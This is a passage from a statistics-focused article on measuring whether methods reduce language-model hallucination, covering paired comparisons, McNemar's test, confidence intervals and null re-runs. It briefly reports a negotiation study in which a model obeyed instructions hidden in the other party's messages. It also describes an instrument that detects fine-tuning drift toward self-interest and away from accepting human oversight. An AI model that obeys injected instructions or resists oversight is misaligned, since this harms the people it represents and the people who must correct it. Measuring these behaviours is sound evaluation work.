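A fixed seed can therefore hide the noise in a comparison. If the researcher repeats the baseline with the same seed, nearly all the answers will match, and the test will seem to have almost no noise. But an intervention that changes the text effectively redraws the answers, so the difference between the two conditions still contains answer noise.

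Even the baseline may not repeat exactly, because a seed controls the random draws but not the arithmetic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) collected thousands of fixed-seed completions from OpenAI's API and found occasional differences, concentrated at a few token positions. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that numerical differences shift the token probabilities, so they may affect sampled answers as well as greedy ones.

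One seed can also give an unrepresentative baseline. *FAITHFUL DELEGATES?* (Liu, 2026) tested models that negotiate on a person's behalf, using the same seeds in every negotiation. Two of the models were then re-run with two further sets of seeds, and the main success rate had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points. But one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, obeyed instructions hidden in the other party's messages in 57%, 46% and 47% of the relevant negotiations across the three sets of seeds. In a separate test, a checklist in the prompt reduced this rate to 20%, which is a drop of 37 points from the first run but only 26 or 27 from the others. The checklist probably helped, but the choice of seed accounts for about 10 points of its apparent benefit.

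### Coupled random numbers

Researchers can get more out of shared randomness by coupling the draws more carefully. A widely used technique adds a separate random number, g, to the log-probability of each token and picks the token with the highest total:

next token = argmax over v of [log P(v | question, text so far) + g(v)]

If each g is drawn from the Gumbel distribution, every token keeps its usual probability. Two conditions can then share the same g for each token without changing either condition's expected hallucination rate.

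No method can make the two conditions pick the same token with probability above 1 − D, where D is half the sum of the absolute differences between their token probabilities. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) found that shared Gumbel noise often comes close to this limit with real language models. *Speculative Coupled Decoding for Training-Free Lossless Acceleration of Autoregressive Visual Generation* (2025) gives a guaranteed minimum of (1 − D)/(1 + D).

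Suppose a mitigation lowers the probability of the false Sotorasib answer from 0.3 to 0.2, so that D = 0.1. Independent draws would agree 62% of the time, while coupled draws would agree between 82% and 90%. The variance of the difference between the two marks is 0.21 + 0.16 = 0.37 with independent draws. At 90% agreement it is 0.09, so the researcher would need about a quarter as many answers for the same precision.

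Experiments suggest that savings of this size are possible. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) compared models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions. Coupling can also reduce grading work, because matching answers need no scores when the aim is to measure a difference (*Scoring What Matters*, 2026). *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) trained other couplings that reduced the variance further than Gumbel noise did in some simulated tests.

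The benefit shrinks as answers get longer. If D is 0.01 at every step and the tokens agree as often as possible, two answers of 100 tokens will be identical only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). After the first difference, the model is continuing two different texts, and the shared noise has less and less effect. If an instruction changes the opening of every answer, sharing the noise may help very little. The researcher also needs control over the sampling software, which most commercial APIs don't allow.

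*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* shows that when a judge picks the better of two answers, coupled and independent draws can produce different rankings of more than two models, even with unlimited samples. A hallucination rate avoids this problem if the grader marks each answer separately.

### Greedy and sampled results side by side

A greedy run adds only one answer per question, so a paper can report both greedy and sampled results, using the same decoding for the baseline and the method in each comparison.

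If the method lowers only the greedy rate, it may have changed the most probable answer on near-tied questions without changing the underlying probabilities much. If it lowers only the sampled rate, it may be making the model's choices less random, in which case lowering the temperature might work as well. It could also have reduced p on difficult questions without making the correct answer the most probable one, which would still help users of a product that samples. For single-token answers, the token probabilities can distinguish between these explanations by showing how much p changed on each question and whether it crossed one-half.

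## Averaging over the randomness: repeated answers and paired comparison

Miller and Wang both recommend leaving the model's sampling unchanged. They treat answer noise as part of the model's behavior, which a researcher should measure and then reduce by averaging over many answers. This takes more compute than a single greedy run, and the researcher has to estimate how precise the average is.

### Splitting the variance

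Across a whole list, the variance of a single mark is the sum of question noise, which comes from differences in p, and answer noise:

total variance = variance of p between questions + average of p(1 − p)

On the example benchmark of 200 questions, where the true hallucination rate is 35.5%, the variance of a single answer's score splits as 0.229 = 0.112 + 0.117, so differences between questions and randomness in the answers contribute about equally.

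The standard error of a hallucination rate measured once on N questions is the square root of the total variance divided by N. Here that is √(0.229 / 200), or 3.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rate, so a measured rate of 35.5% would have an interval of 28.9% to 42.1%. Over many repeated measurements, 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true rate.

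The difference between two runs of the unchanged model also had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, but it included answer noise from both runs and no question noise. The two figures match only because answer noise and question noise are nearly equal in this example.

When each answer is marked yes or no, the total variance is r(1 − r), where r is the measured rate, so one run is enough to calculate the standard error. Estimating how much of that error comes from randomness in the answers requires at least two answers per question.

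### How many answers per question

Averaging K answers per question shrinks only the answer noise:

standard error² = (question variance + answer variance / K) / N

In Miller's case, probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a question variance of 1/12 and an answer variance of 1/6. Two answers per question then cut the total variance by a third, and four cut it by half. The reduction can never exceed two-thirds, because the question variance remains. Miller's rule is to stop raising K once the answer variance divided by K is much smaller than the question variance. On the example benchmark, the standard error falls from 3.4 points with one answer to 2.9 with two and 2.5 with ten, and it would still be 2.4 with unlimited answers.

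Applying the rule requires an estimate of the split, and the obvious estimate is biased. The averages of K answers differ between questions partly because the questions differ and partly because each average still contains some answer noise. Wang subtracts the leftover noise:

question variance ≈ variance of the K-answer averages − (average variance within questions) / K

The correction matters most when comparing two similar models, whose true differences vary little from question to question. Wang tested this on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, with five answers per question. The uncorrected estimate was still off by about 70% with 2,000 redrawn questions. Adding questions doesn't help, because every question has the same bias.

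Many papers instead run the whole benchmark a few times and report the standard deviation of the scores. This leaves out question noise and measures answer noise imprecisely. Wang simulated 100 questions with five answers each, and the estimate from the five run totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the spread within each question. Three runs of the example benchmark, whose true standard deviation is 2.4 points, could easily give a figure as low as 0.4 or as high as 4.6.

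Suppose a researcher can afford B answers in total and has as many questions as needed. Substituting N = B/K into the formula gives:

standard error² = (K × question variance + answer variance) / B

This is smallest when K is 1, so adding a new question helps more than repeating an answer if both cost the same. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found the same in simulations based on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Differences between questions made up 80% of the variance, and asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as an allocation planned from a pilot study.

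But good questions are often scarce, because someone has to write them and check the answers. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, divide a fixed budget between running different tasks and repeating selected ones. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, their intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

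The number of answers can also differ between questions. *Position* (2025), a paper on grounding AI evaluations in a theory of capability, proposes Neyman allocation, which gives each question a number of answers proportional to the standard deviation of its marks. With an average of ten answers per question on the example benchmark, the uncertain questions would get about 16 each and the easy ones 7. For these 200 questions, this would reduce the standard deviation of the measured rate only slightly, from 0.76 to 0.71 points. The researcher must also estimate each question's standard deviation from a pilot. If the pilot has two answers per question, both will receive the same mark half the time even when p is 0.5. The estimated standard deviation will then be zero, and the procedure will assign that question no more answers.

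### Why pairing helps

Two conditions tested on the same questions share the same easy and hard questions. A paired comparison uses this by subtracting the scores question by question and analysing the differences. If A is the baseline and B the mitigation method, the variance of a difference is:

Var(sA − sB) = Var(sA) + Var(sB) − 2 Cov(sA, sB)

The covariance measures how far the two scores rise and fall together. A hard question raises both, so it adds to the covariance. The random draws don't, because the two runs draw their answers separately, and bad luck in one has no connection with luck in the other. Writing out the two kinds of noise gives:

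Var(sA − sB) = Var(pA − pB) + answer variance of A / K + answer variance of B / K

Dividing this variance by N and taking the square root gives the paired standard error. Difficulty that affects both conditions equally cancels in pA − pB, but the answer noise of the two conditions adds, and only more answers can reduce it.

If a method has no effect, pA − pB is zero on every question, so only answer noise remains. The table shows the standard error of the difference on the example benchmark.

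| | One answer per question | Ten answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 4.8 points | 3.5 points |
| Paired | 3.4 points | 1.1 points |

Pairing requires no extra answers, and here it reduces the noise slightly more than collecting ten times as many answers does. Combining the two methods reduces it much more, and Wang found the same pattern on real programming problems.

The standard error of 1.1 points applies to a method that has no effect or the same effect on every question. Most methods help on some questions more than others, which adds question noise back. Suppose a method lowers p from 0.5 to 0.3 on the 60 uncertain questions, a true reduction of 6 points. With ten answers per question, the standard error rises to 1.2 points, because another list might contain more or fewer uncertain questions. Asking 2,000 different questions once each would give a standard error of 1.1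 points, so in this comparison repeated answers are nearly as good as new questions.

A method whose effect differs more between questions leaves more uncertainty. Suppose a new instruction lowers p to 0 on half of the uncertain questions and raises it to 1 on the other half. Its average effect is zero, but the measured effect would vary from one list of 200 questions to another with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, however many answers the researcher collected to each question.

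Papers often print a separate error bar for each condition, and a reader can't recover the paired standard error from those alone. Miller asks researchers to report the correlation between the scores as well, which gives:

paired standard error² = SEA² + SEB² − 2 × SEA × SEB × correlation

Two runs of the example model have a correlation of 0.49. A reader who doesn't know the correlation can treat the runs as independent, but will usually overestimate the error. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) calculate that the overestimate is about 2.2-fold for two versions of a model with 50% accuracy when only 10% of their marks differ. A difference of that size is typical when engineers compress a model to make it cheaper to run.

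### Counting corrections and breakages

With one answer per question in each condition, a paired trial reduces to four counts. Two runs of the unchanged example model would on average produce these:

| | Hallucination in second run | Clean in second run |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination in first run | 48 | 23 |
| Clean in first run | 23 | 106 |

The 48 and 106 pairs that agree contribute nothing to the difference between the runs. McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the discordant pairs, where the two marks differ. There are about 47 of them here. If the method has no effect, each discordant pair is as likely to be a correction as a breakage, like a coin toss. With c corrections and b breakages, the test statistic is:

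(c − b)² / (c + b)

A result is significant at the 5% level if this exceeds 3.84, the square of 1.96. With 46.7 discordant pairs, a method needs a net gain of about 14 answers (1.96 × √46.7 = 13.4), or 7 points. The drop from 71 to 63 hallucinations described earlier is a net gain of only 8. If it came from 27 corrections and 19 breakages, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 30% of the time.

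Kübler and colleagues use an exact version of the test that calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly. With 47 discordant pairs, 31 corrections and 16 breakages give a two-sided p-value (the chance of a split at least that uneven in either direction) of about 0.04, while 30 and 17 give about 0.08. Their test is one-sided because they only want to detect lost accuracy. A mitigation method can make hallucination worse, so a two-sided test is safer unless the researcher committed to one direction beforehand.

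Small trials need very lopsided results to reach statistical significance. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with 20 hypothetical tasks, on which a new method fixes eight failures and breaks one success. The success rate rises by 35 percentage points, but the exact p-value is 0.04, just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

The four counts can also show instability that the totals don't. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a repeat test of the unchanged model Opus 5 on 18 flawed problems. The total went from 9 to 8, but seven verdicts changed, four in one direction and three in the other.

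Some hallucination studies already use McNemar's test. *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) applies it to pairs of texts that differ only in a person's social attributes. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compares versions of a model on the same 240 samples. Two of the fine-tuned versions differed on 46 samples, about as many as in the example, and the test gave a p-value of 0.0051. That requires a net difference of roughly 20 answers or more, which two runs of one model would rarely produce.

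Since only discordant pairs count, Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping questions whose marks are unlikely to change. They cut MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by almost half while keeping most of the questions that did change. On the example benchmark, dropping the 100 easy questions would halve the amount of testing and lose only about 10 of the 47 expected discordant pairs. Dropping questions suits tests of model compression, which mostly changes answers that were already borderline. It is riskier when testing a mitigation method. A retrieval system, for example, may fetch a misleading page for a question the model used to answer correctly every time, and the shortened test would miss the new error.

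McNemar's test needs a single mark per question in each condition. With several answers per question, the researcher can average their marks first and use the paired standard error.

### The bootstrap over questions

The bootstrap is another way to calculate an interval. The researcher draws 200 questions at random from the original 200, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each question keeps all its answers from both conditions. The researcher calculates the difference in hallucination rates, repeats the process thousands of times, and uses the range of the middle 95% of results as the interval.

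Resampling whole questions is especially useful when a test has several layers of repetition. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) studies systems that search for documents and then answer from them. Its main experiments include repeated searches for each question and repeated answers from the same documents. It resamples whole questions 10,000 times, which keeps all the repeats of a question together.

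For simple averages over many questions, the bootstrap adds little. Wang shows that it gives essentially the same answer as the paired standard error and the sign test, which is the exact form of McNemar's test for yes-or-no marks. With 31 corrections and 16 breakages on 200 questions, the reduction is 7.5 points, with a paired interval of 0.9 to 14.1. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the score is complicated.

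### Results that belong together

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent of one another. Often they aren't. A reading test may ask 15 questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will get several of them wrong. Results that share a source in this way form a cluster, and Miller recommends clustered standard errors. For each cluster, the researcher adds up the deviations from the overall average, squares the sum, and then combines the clusters:

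clustered standard error² = (1/n²) × sum over clusters of (sum of deviations in the cluster)²

If the deviations within a cluster are unrelated, they tend to cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they all have the same sign, squaring their sum makes the error much larger. Miller calculated both the clustered and ordinary errors for real models. The clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and only 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H. The same formula applies to the question-by-question differences when comparing two conditions.

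Long answers create the same problem when the hallucination rate counts claims. A model that confuses two people with the same name may produce a dozen false claims in one biography. Suppose 200 answers contain 20 claims each, and the correctness of claims within an answer has a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the measured rate is then 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times what it would be for independent claims, so the 4,000 claims give about as much precision as 830 independent ones. Two answers to the same question rarely contain the same claims, so a paired comparison has to match answers by question and keep all the claims in each answer together.

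### Why ten answers are not ten questions

Repeated answers to one question are also a cluster. If a researcher collects ten answers to each of 200 questions on the example benchmark, the correct standard error is 2.5 points. Using all 2,000 marks as the sample size gives √(0.229 / 2,000), or 1.1 points, and the resulting nominal 95% interval would contain the true rate only about 60% of the time. This calculated error also shrinks towards zero as the researcher collects more answers to the same questions, but the question noise remains.

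The same mistake can make a useless method look effective. The instruction that fixes half of the uncertain questions and breaks the other half has no average effect on the population of questions. But if a researcher pairs each question's ten answers across the two conditions and runs McNemar's test on the 2,000 pairs as if they came from separate questions, about 32% of such trials would be significant at the 5% level. With 100 answers per question, about 73% would be. If the researcher averages the answers to each question first and then uses the paired standard error, the false positive rate stays near 5%.

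The significant differences in these trials are usually real for the 200 questions on the list, and are false positives only if they are taken to hold for other questions.

### The dispute over small samples

The interval of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. Miller applies the theorem to tests with many questions, and Wang considers more than 100 enough. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position*, a different paper from the one on Neyman allocation, that researchers shouldn't use the theorem with fewer than a few hundred questions.

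Their evidence comes from simulations with known true accuracies, drawn evenly between 0 and 1. They simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and counted how often each type of interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also did poorly. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found similar shortfalls with fewer than 50 questions, even for proportions between 0.5 and 0.7, where the normal approximation should work best.

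A miss rate of 7.5% instead of 5% is a small error compared with the error from treating repeated answers as separate questions. The normal approximation fails more seriously when hallucinations are rare. If a run has no hallucinations, the estimated variance is zero and the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the model could never hallucinate.

The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for a single model, avoids this. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) also adopts it, and reports that its coverage is close to the intended level with as few as three runs. With z = 1.96, it is:

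[r + z²/2N ± z√(r(1 − r)/N + z²/4N²)] / (1 + z²/N)

The table compares the two intervals for 200 questions answered once each.

| Hallucinations | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 71 | 28.9% to 42.1% | 29.2% to 42.3% |
| 2 | −0.4% to 2.4% | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.9% |

The choice of interval makes almost no difference when there are 71 hallucinations, but when there are only two, the normal interval includes impossible negative rates and its upper limit is too low. Finding no hallucinations in 200 answers is compatible with a true hallucination rate of nearly 2%.

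Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian intervals, which start with a prior describing how plausible each hallucination rate is before the test and update it with the results. With a flat prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible, h hallucinations in N answers give a Beta(1 + h, 1 + N − h) distribution for the rate. If none of 200 answers contains a hallucination, the upper limit is 1.8%, almost the same as Wilson's. To address the usual objection that the prior is arbitrary, Bowyer and colleagues' results can be used: they tested the flat prior on models that were mostly very good or very bad, and the interval's coverage generally didn't fall below that of the normal interval.

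The Bayesian approach extends more easily to complicated designs. In the simulations, it was the only one with the right coverage for small clustered tests, and it clearly beat the alternatives for small paired ones. But *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports that a small-sample Bayesian method for paired yes-or-no results gets worse beyond about 125 questions. The paired method of Bowyer and colleagues may be prone to this because it draws 10,000 possible pairs of rates at random and weights them by how well they fit the data, and fewer of those draws fit well as the number of questions grows. Arawjo agrees with Bowyer and colleagues about the bootstrap and warns against using its intervals with fewer than 100 questions.

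Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation is usually good enough when its assumptions hold. They decline to give an exact cutoff, and argue that researchers may as well always use the alternatives because they are just as easy and no worse on large tests. This argument is convincing for a single hallucination rate, but the paired standard error and McNemar's test remain reasonable for a paired comparison on several hundred questions with many discordant pairs.

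With few discordant pairs, the choice of test can change the conclusion. Suppose a model hallucinates on 5 of 200 questions, and on none of them with a mitigation method. The normal approximation gives a p-value of about 0.02, but the exact McNemar test gives 0.06, because the probability that five fair coin tosses all land the same way is 1/16. To reach significance on the exact test, a method must make at least six corrections, even with no breakages. If a model hallucinates on fewer than six of the 200 questions (3%), no method can reach significance with one answer per question, even if it eliminates hallucination.

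### What averages hide about single questions

Averaging over repeated answers estimates how often a user who asks once will see a hallucination. Wang points out that this can be the wrong target. If a method lowers p from 0.4 to 0.1 on every question, single answers improve greatly, but a majority vote over many answers from the unchanged model would also be right nearly every time, provided software can detect equivalent answers. With enough sampled answers, even a fall from 40% to 39% becomes statistically significant, so the researcher also has to decide how large a reduction is worth having.

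An average over 200 questions can be precise even when the estimate for each question is poor. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan et al. (2026) asked four models each factual question three times and counted a question as hallucinated only if all three answers were wrong. They then separated questions on which the model repeated one wrong answer from those on which its wrong answers varied.

A check of these labels, which separate repeated errors from scattered ones, used 18 answers to each of 150 questions from LLaDA, a model that writes by gradually filling in masked text. Labels based on three answers matched those based on all 18 for about 79% of the questions where the model hallucinated. The estimated share of answers that agreed with the most common one was off by 0.14 on average when it came from a single set of three, and by 0.009 when averaged over many sets of three. The 79% applies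 to one model and to the distinction between repeated and scattered errors, so it doesn't measure how often three answers misjudge whether a model hallucinates.

The all-three-wrong rule also lowers the measured hallucination rate. On the example benchmark it would give about 18% instead of 35.5%, and the rate would fall further with each extra answer. Averaging the marks avoids this because the expected rate is the same for every K.

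Labelling questions as stable or unstable is unreliable for the same reason. When p is 0.5, three answers all get the same mark a quarter of the time, so about 15 of the 60 uncertain questions would look stable. Estimating p for one such question to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 answers.

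## Comparing with a re-run of the unchanged model

Averaging over many answers gives a precise estimate of how much a method changes the hallucination rate. But many papers also report how many hallucinations the method corrected, and some of those answers would have had no hallucination if the researcher had asked the unchanged model again. A null re-run shows how many, by running the unchanged model a second time and analysing the results as if they came from a treatment.

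Researchers who favour this approach credit a method only with what it achieves beyond a re-run of the unchanged model. For a fair comparison, the same event, such as a detector flagging an answer, must trigger both the method and the re-run, and both must draw the same number of new answers.

### A plain re-run in robotics

Sheng and colleagues used a null re-run to test a correction system for robots, which poses the same statistical problem as measuring hallucination reduction. An existing control model moves a simulated robot arm. When a monitor detects that the arm has stalled, a small neural network takes over for 40 time steps, and then control returns to the existing model.

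The control model samples its actions, so it can fail in a scene on one run and succeed on the next. Three runs from the same starting scene gave inconsistent results in 39% to 60% of scenes, depending on the task. The simulator adds no randomness. When the researchers fixed the model's random draws as well as the starting scene, three repeats agreed in all 100 scenes they tried.

Each of the four tasks had 324 starting scenes, and the researchers ran each scene three times with the correction system and three times without it, for a total of 3,888 paired episodes. They also compared repeated runs of the unchanged model on the same scenes.

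| Task | Failures rescued by the system | Failures that succeeded on a plain re-run | Net change in success rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a block with a hammer | 63.5% | 43.2% | +13.5 points (9.4 to 17.7) |
| Rotating a QR code | 40.7% | 43.3% | +0.6 points (−2.9 to 4.2) |
| Placing an object, left | 22.5% | 20.8% | +2.3 points (−1.0 to 5.6) |
| Placing an object, right | 21.5% | 21.5% | −0.8 points (−4.3 to 2.5) |

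The system clearly helped on the hammer task, although a plain re-run would have achieved about two-thirds of its rescue rate. The other three tasks showed no detectable gain, but the intervals don't rule out small ones, of up to 5.6 points on one task. On the QR code task, the system fixed 41% of failures and a plain re-run fixed 43%, so a paper that reported only the rescues could have credited the system with fixing 41%.

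The researchers fixed their rules and sample sizes before running the test scenes. The average gain across tasks was 6.9 points in an earlier round on separate development scenes and 3.9 points in the main test.

Sheng and colleagues also replaced the neural network with a simple script that moves the arm back to where it was 120 steps earlier. On the hammer task, the script raised the success rate by 14.9 points when the monitor triggered it and by 15.3 points when a timer did. They found no detectable difference between the script and the network, so the gain seems to come from backing up and trying again. Pausing the arm at the same point, or making one fixed movement, changed the success rate by less than two points, so an interruption alone doesn't explain the gain.

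The study covers one control model in one simulator, and most of its conclusions depend on the hammer task. Its survey of other work on correcting robots during a task found no study that subtracted the results of a plain re-run.

### Corrections, breakages and the net reduction

A rescue corresponds to a correction in a hallucination trial, and a success that turns into a failure corresponds to a breakage. The relationship that Sheng and colleagues use for robots then becomes:

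net reduction = correction rate × baseline hallucination rate − breakage rate × clean share

The drop in the hallucination rate is the share of all answers that lost a hallucination minus the share that gained one. This is exact for any paired comparison with yes-or-no marks. On the hammer task, the unchanged model failed 46% of the time, so the clean share, the proportion of baseline answers without a hallucination, was 54%. Of the failed answers, 63.5% became clean, and of the clean answers, 29.1% became failures. The drop was therefore 0.635 × 0.46 − 0.291 × 0.54 = 0.135, or 13.5 points.

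On the example benchmark, the correction and breakage rates of a plain re-run, 32.9% and 18.1%, cancel out:

32.9% × 35.5% − 18.1% × 64.5% = 11.7 − 11.7 = 0 points

With 129 clean answers and 71 hallucinations, a method reduces the hallucination rate only if its correction rate is more than 129/71 = 1.8 times its breakage rate. A method that corrects 30% of the hallucinations and breaks 20% of the clean answers would produce about 4 more hallucinations than before.

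The required ratio rises as the model improves. If a model hallucinates on only 5% of questions, a method that corrects half of the hallucinations and breaks 3% of the clean answers makes it slightly worse. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) derives the same relationship for language models that revise their own answers, and points out that revision is therefore especially risky for models that already answer most questions correctly.

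### Why a null re-run cannot change the net reduction

A null re-run has an expected net effect of zero. Subtracting its correction and breakage rates from a method's therefore changes how much of the gain is attributed to corrections and how much to breakages, but not the total. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and their gain on the hammer task is 13.5 points with or without the null re-run. Anyone who wants only the net reduction can ignore the re-run.

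The null re-run can show how the method achieves its gain. The table compares two imaginary methods on the example benchmark. One lowers p, the probability of hallucinating, from 0.5 to 0.3 on the 60 uncertain questions. The other lowers it from 0.9 to 0.6 on the 40 hard questions.

| | Plain re-run | Helps on uncertain questions | Helps on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction rate | 33% | 41% | 48% |
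| Breakage rate | 18% | 13% | 17% |
| Net reduction | 0 points | 6 points | 6 points |
| Part from extra corrections | – | 3.0 points | 5.4 points |
| Part from avoided breakages | – | 3.0 points | 0.6 points |

Both methods lower the hallucination rate by 6 points. The method that helps on uncertain questions gets half of its gain by preventing clean answers from turning into hallucinations, which a correction rate doesn't measure. The method that helps on hard questions gets nearly all of its gain from corrections that re-running the unchanged model wouldn't have made.

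A researcher who has already done a null re-run can also use it to measure the net reduction more precisely, by comparing the method with the average of the two baseline runs. For a method with no effect, this lowers the standard deviation of the measured difference from 3.4 points to 3.0. Subtracting the change between the two baseline runs from the method's gain doesn't help, because the first baseline run cancels out and leaves a comparison with the second.

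Averaging isn't safe if the researcher used the first run to choose which questions to test, because of regression to the mean.

### Correction rates for selected answers

A null re-run is essential when a paper reports only what happened to answers that had already failed. Without results for the answers that were initially clean, the reader can't calculate the net reduction, and the correction rate can be above zero even if the method does nothing. On the example benchmark, a claim that a method "fixed 40% of hallucinations" should be compared with the 33% that disappear when the unchanged model is re-run. The same claim would be much stronger evidence on a benchmark where every hallucination had p near one.

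The same problem can arise when researchers select answers that a method made worse. In *HALMES*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) study contrastive decoding for image captions, a family of methods that adjusts token probabilities to suppress objects that aren't in the image. Contrastive decoding made some captions worse than ordinary decoding. HALMES applies contrastive decoding only when a detector finds signs of an approaching hallucination, and this rescued around 60% of the worsened captions in most settings.

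Some of those captions probably got worse by chance. If the example model answered a question cleanly in one run and hallucinated in a second, a third run would be clean 53% of the time. Captions have more detailed scores than yes or no, so 53% isn't a direct estimate for HALMES. But a second run of ordinary contrastive decoding would show how many of the rescues required the detector.

### Noise that the formulas miss

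Null runs can also reveal variation that the usual formulas leave out. Sheng and colleagues ran the hammer task in eleven rounds with identical code and the same 324 pairs. The unchanged model's highest and lowest success rates differed by 14.5 points. They calculate that random sampling would produce a range of about 9 points if the pairs were independent, and somewhat more because each scene appears three times.

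The formulas may underestimate the variation by even more than this comparison shows. Every round used the same scenes, so only the model's own randomness should have changed the result. The plain re-run's correction and breakage rates imply an expected range of about 8 points. Sheng and colleagues call the excess variation "drift". They found no trend over time and don't attribute the drift to any cause.

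Drift matters most when a researcher compares a method with an old baseline. If the baseline and the method run side by side, a change that affects both equally cancels out. A null re-run can measure drift only if its two runs are as far apart in time as the runs in the real comparison. Two baseline runs from the same afternoon, for example, are little help in estimating drift since a baseline run last month.

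### Kaplan's calibrated instrument

A single null re-run isn't enough to check whether a test works properly, because one small difference could easily be luck. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore uses many null runs. Its instrument measures alignment rather than hallucination, testing whether fine-tuning has made a model more self-interested, less accepting of human oversight or more willing to comply with harmful requests.

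Each model version answered every question twice under each setting. Since nothing had changed between the two samples, the true difference was zero. On the self-interest questions, the measured differences were typically about 3 points and averaged 0.6 points over 40 comparisons. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40, the 5% that theory predicts. It excluded zero in 1 of 40 comparisons for the oversight questions and in none for the harmful requests.

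Forty comparisons are only a rough check, because a test with an actual false positive rate of 10% would give two or fewer false positives about 22% of the time.

Null runs show whether an instrument reports changes that aren't there, but a broken instrument that always reads zero would also pass. Kaplan therefore created changes of known strength, called doses, by fine-tuning one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on sets of 6,000 medical questions in which a chosen share of the answers was subtly harmful. With the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off, the share of aligned answers to the self-interest questions fell by about 5 percentage points at a dose of 25%, 15 at 50%, 30 at 75% and 43 at 100%.

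The control for each dose was a model fine-tuned only on correct advice. Fine-tuning can change a model whatever the training data contains, so comparing with the original model would have mixed that effect with the effect of the harmful advice. When testing a new instruction, a hallucination trial could similarly add harmless text of equal length to the baseline prompt. It could also create doses by putting the correct answer in the prompt for a known share of questions.

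Kaplan also reports an equivalence bound when the instrument finds no change. The bound is the smallest range centered on zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval, and it indicates how large a change could still be present. Suppose a method reduces hallucinations by a measured 0.5 points on the example benchmark. With one answer per question, the 90% interval runs from −5.1 to 6.1 points, so the bound is ±6.1 points. With ten answers per question, the bound shrinks to ±2.3 points, which is much better evidence that the method has little effect.

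An equivalence bound supports a claim of "no important change" only if someone has decided how large an important change would be, preferably before seeing the data. Kaplan uses ±5 points as a reference but acknowledges not having set that threshold before the measurements.

The bound also applies only to the settings tested. With reasoning on, the model that had received 75% harmful advice was indistinguishable from the one that had received only correct advice. With reasoning off, its share of aligned answers was 30 points lower.

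Even a careful null test can miss some sources of variation. Kaplan's results for the unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between server instances, and some dose comparisons used different instances. To measure that difference, a null test would have to compare runs of the unmodified model on different instances.

### Matching the trigger

Re-running the unchanged model has an expected net effect of zero on the hallucination rate only if the researcher re-runs every question or chooses questions without looking at the answers. Many mitigation methods change only the answers that a detector has flagged. Re-running the unchanged model on just those questions can lower the hallucination rate, because many of the clean answers are not flagged and are therefore kept.

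If the detector's decision depends only on whether the answer is false, the expected reduction from plain regeneration is:

(share of hallucinations flagged − share of clean answers flagged) × average p(1 − p)

The average of p(1 − p) on the example benchmark is 11.7 points. Suppose a detector flags 80% of the hallucinations and 10% of the clean answers. Asking again whenever it flags an answer would lower the hallucination rate by 0.7 × 11.7 = 8.2 points, from 35.5% to 27.3%. A method that uses the same detector and adds a special correction prompt has to lower the rate by more than 8.2 points to show that the prompt helps, because the detector and the second attempt would achieve that much without it.

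The robot study contains a similar calculation. Sheng and colleagues estimate that recognising every failure at the end of an episode, resetting the scene and trying again would raise success on the hammer task by about 19.9 points, compared with 13.5 points from their correction system. They did not run this retry, and their system can neither detect failures at the end of an episode nor reset objects, but they recommend the retry as the comparison for any system that can do both.

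A detector can be accurate overall and still be useless for plain regeneration. If it identifies difficult questions but can't distinguish false from correct answers to the same question, it will flag both equally often. Corrections and breakages will then cancel on each question. Measuring the null re-run with the real detector avoids having to guess whether it has this problem.

To match the trigger, the researcher runs the same detector on the same baseline answers and regenerates the flagged ones with the original prompt. Other controls keep the intervention but change its timing. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) uses such a control with agents, language models that use tools such as search and booking systems. Its software checks each tool's output for signs of an error, such as a negative price. When it finds one, it adds a warning and a list of other tools the agent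 could use.

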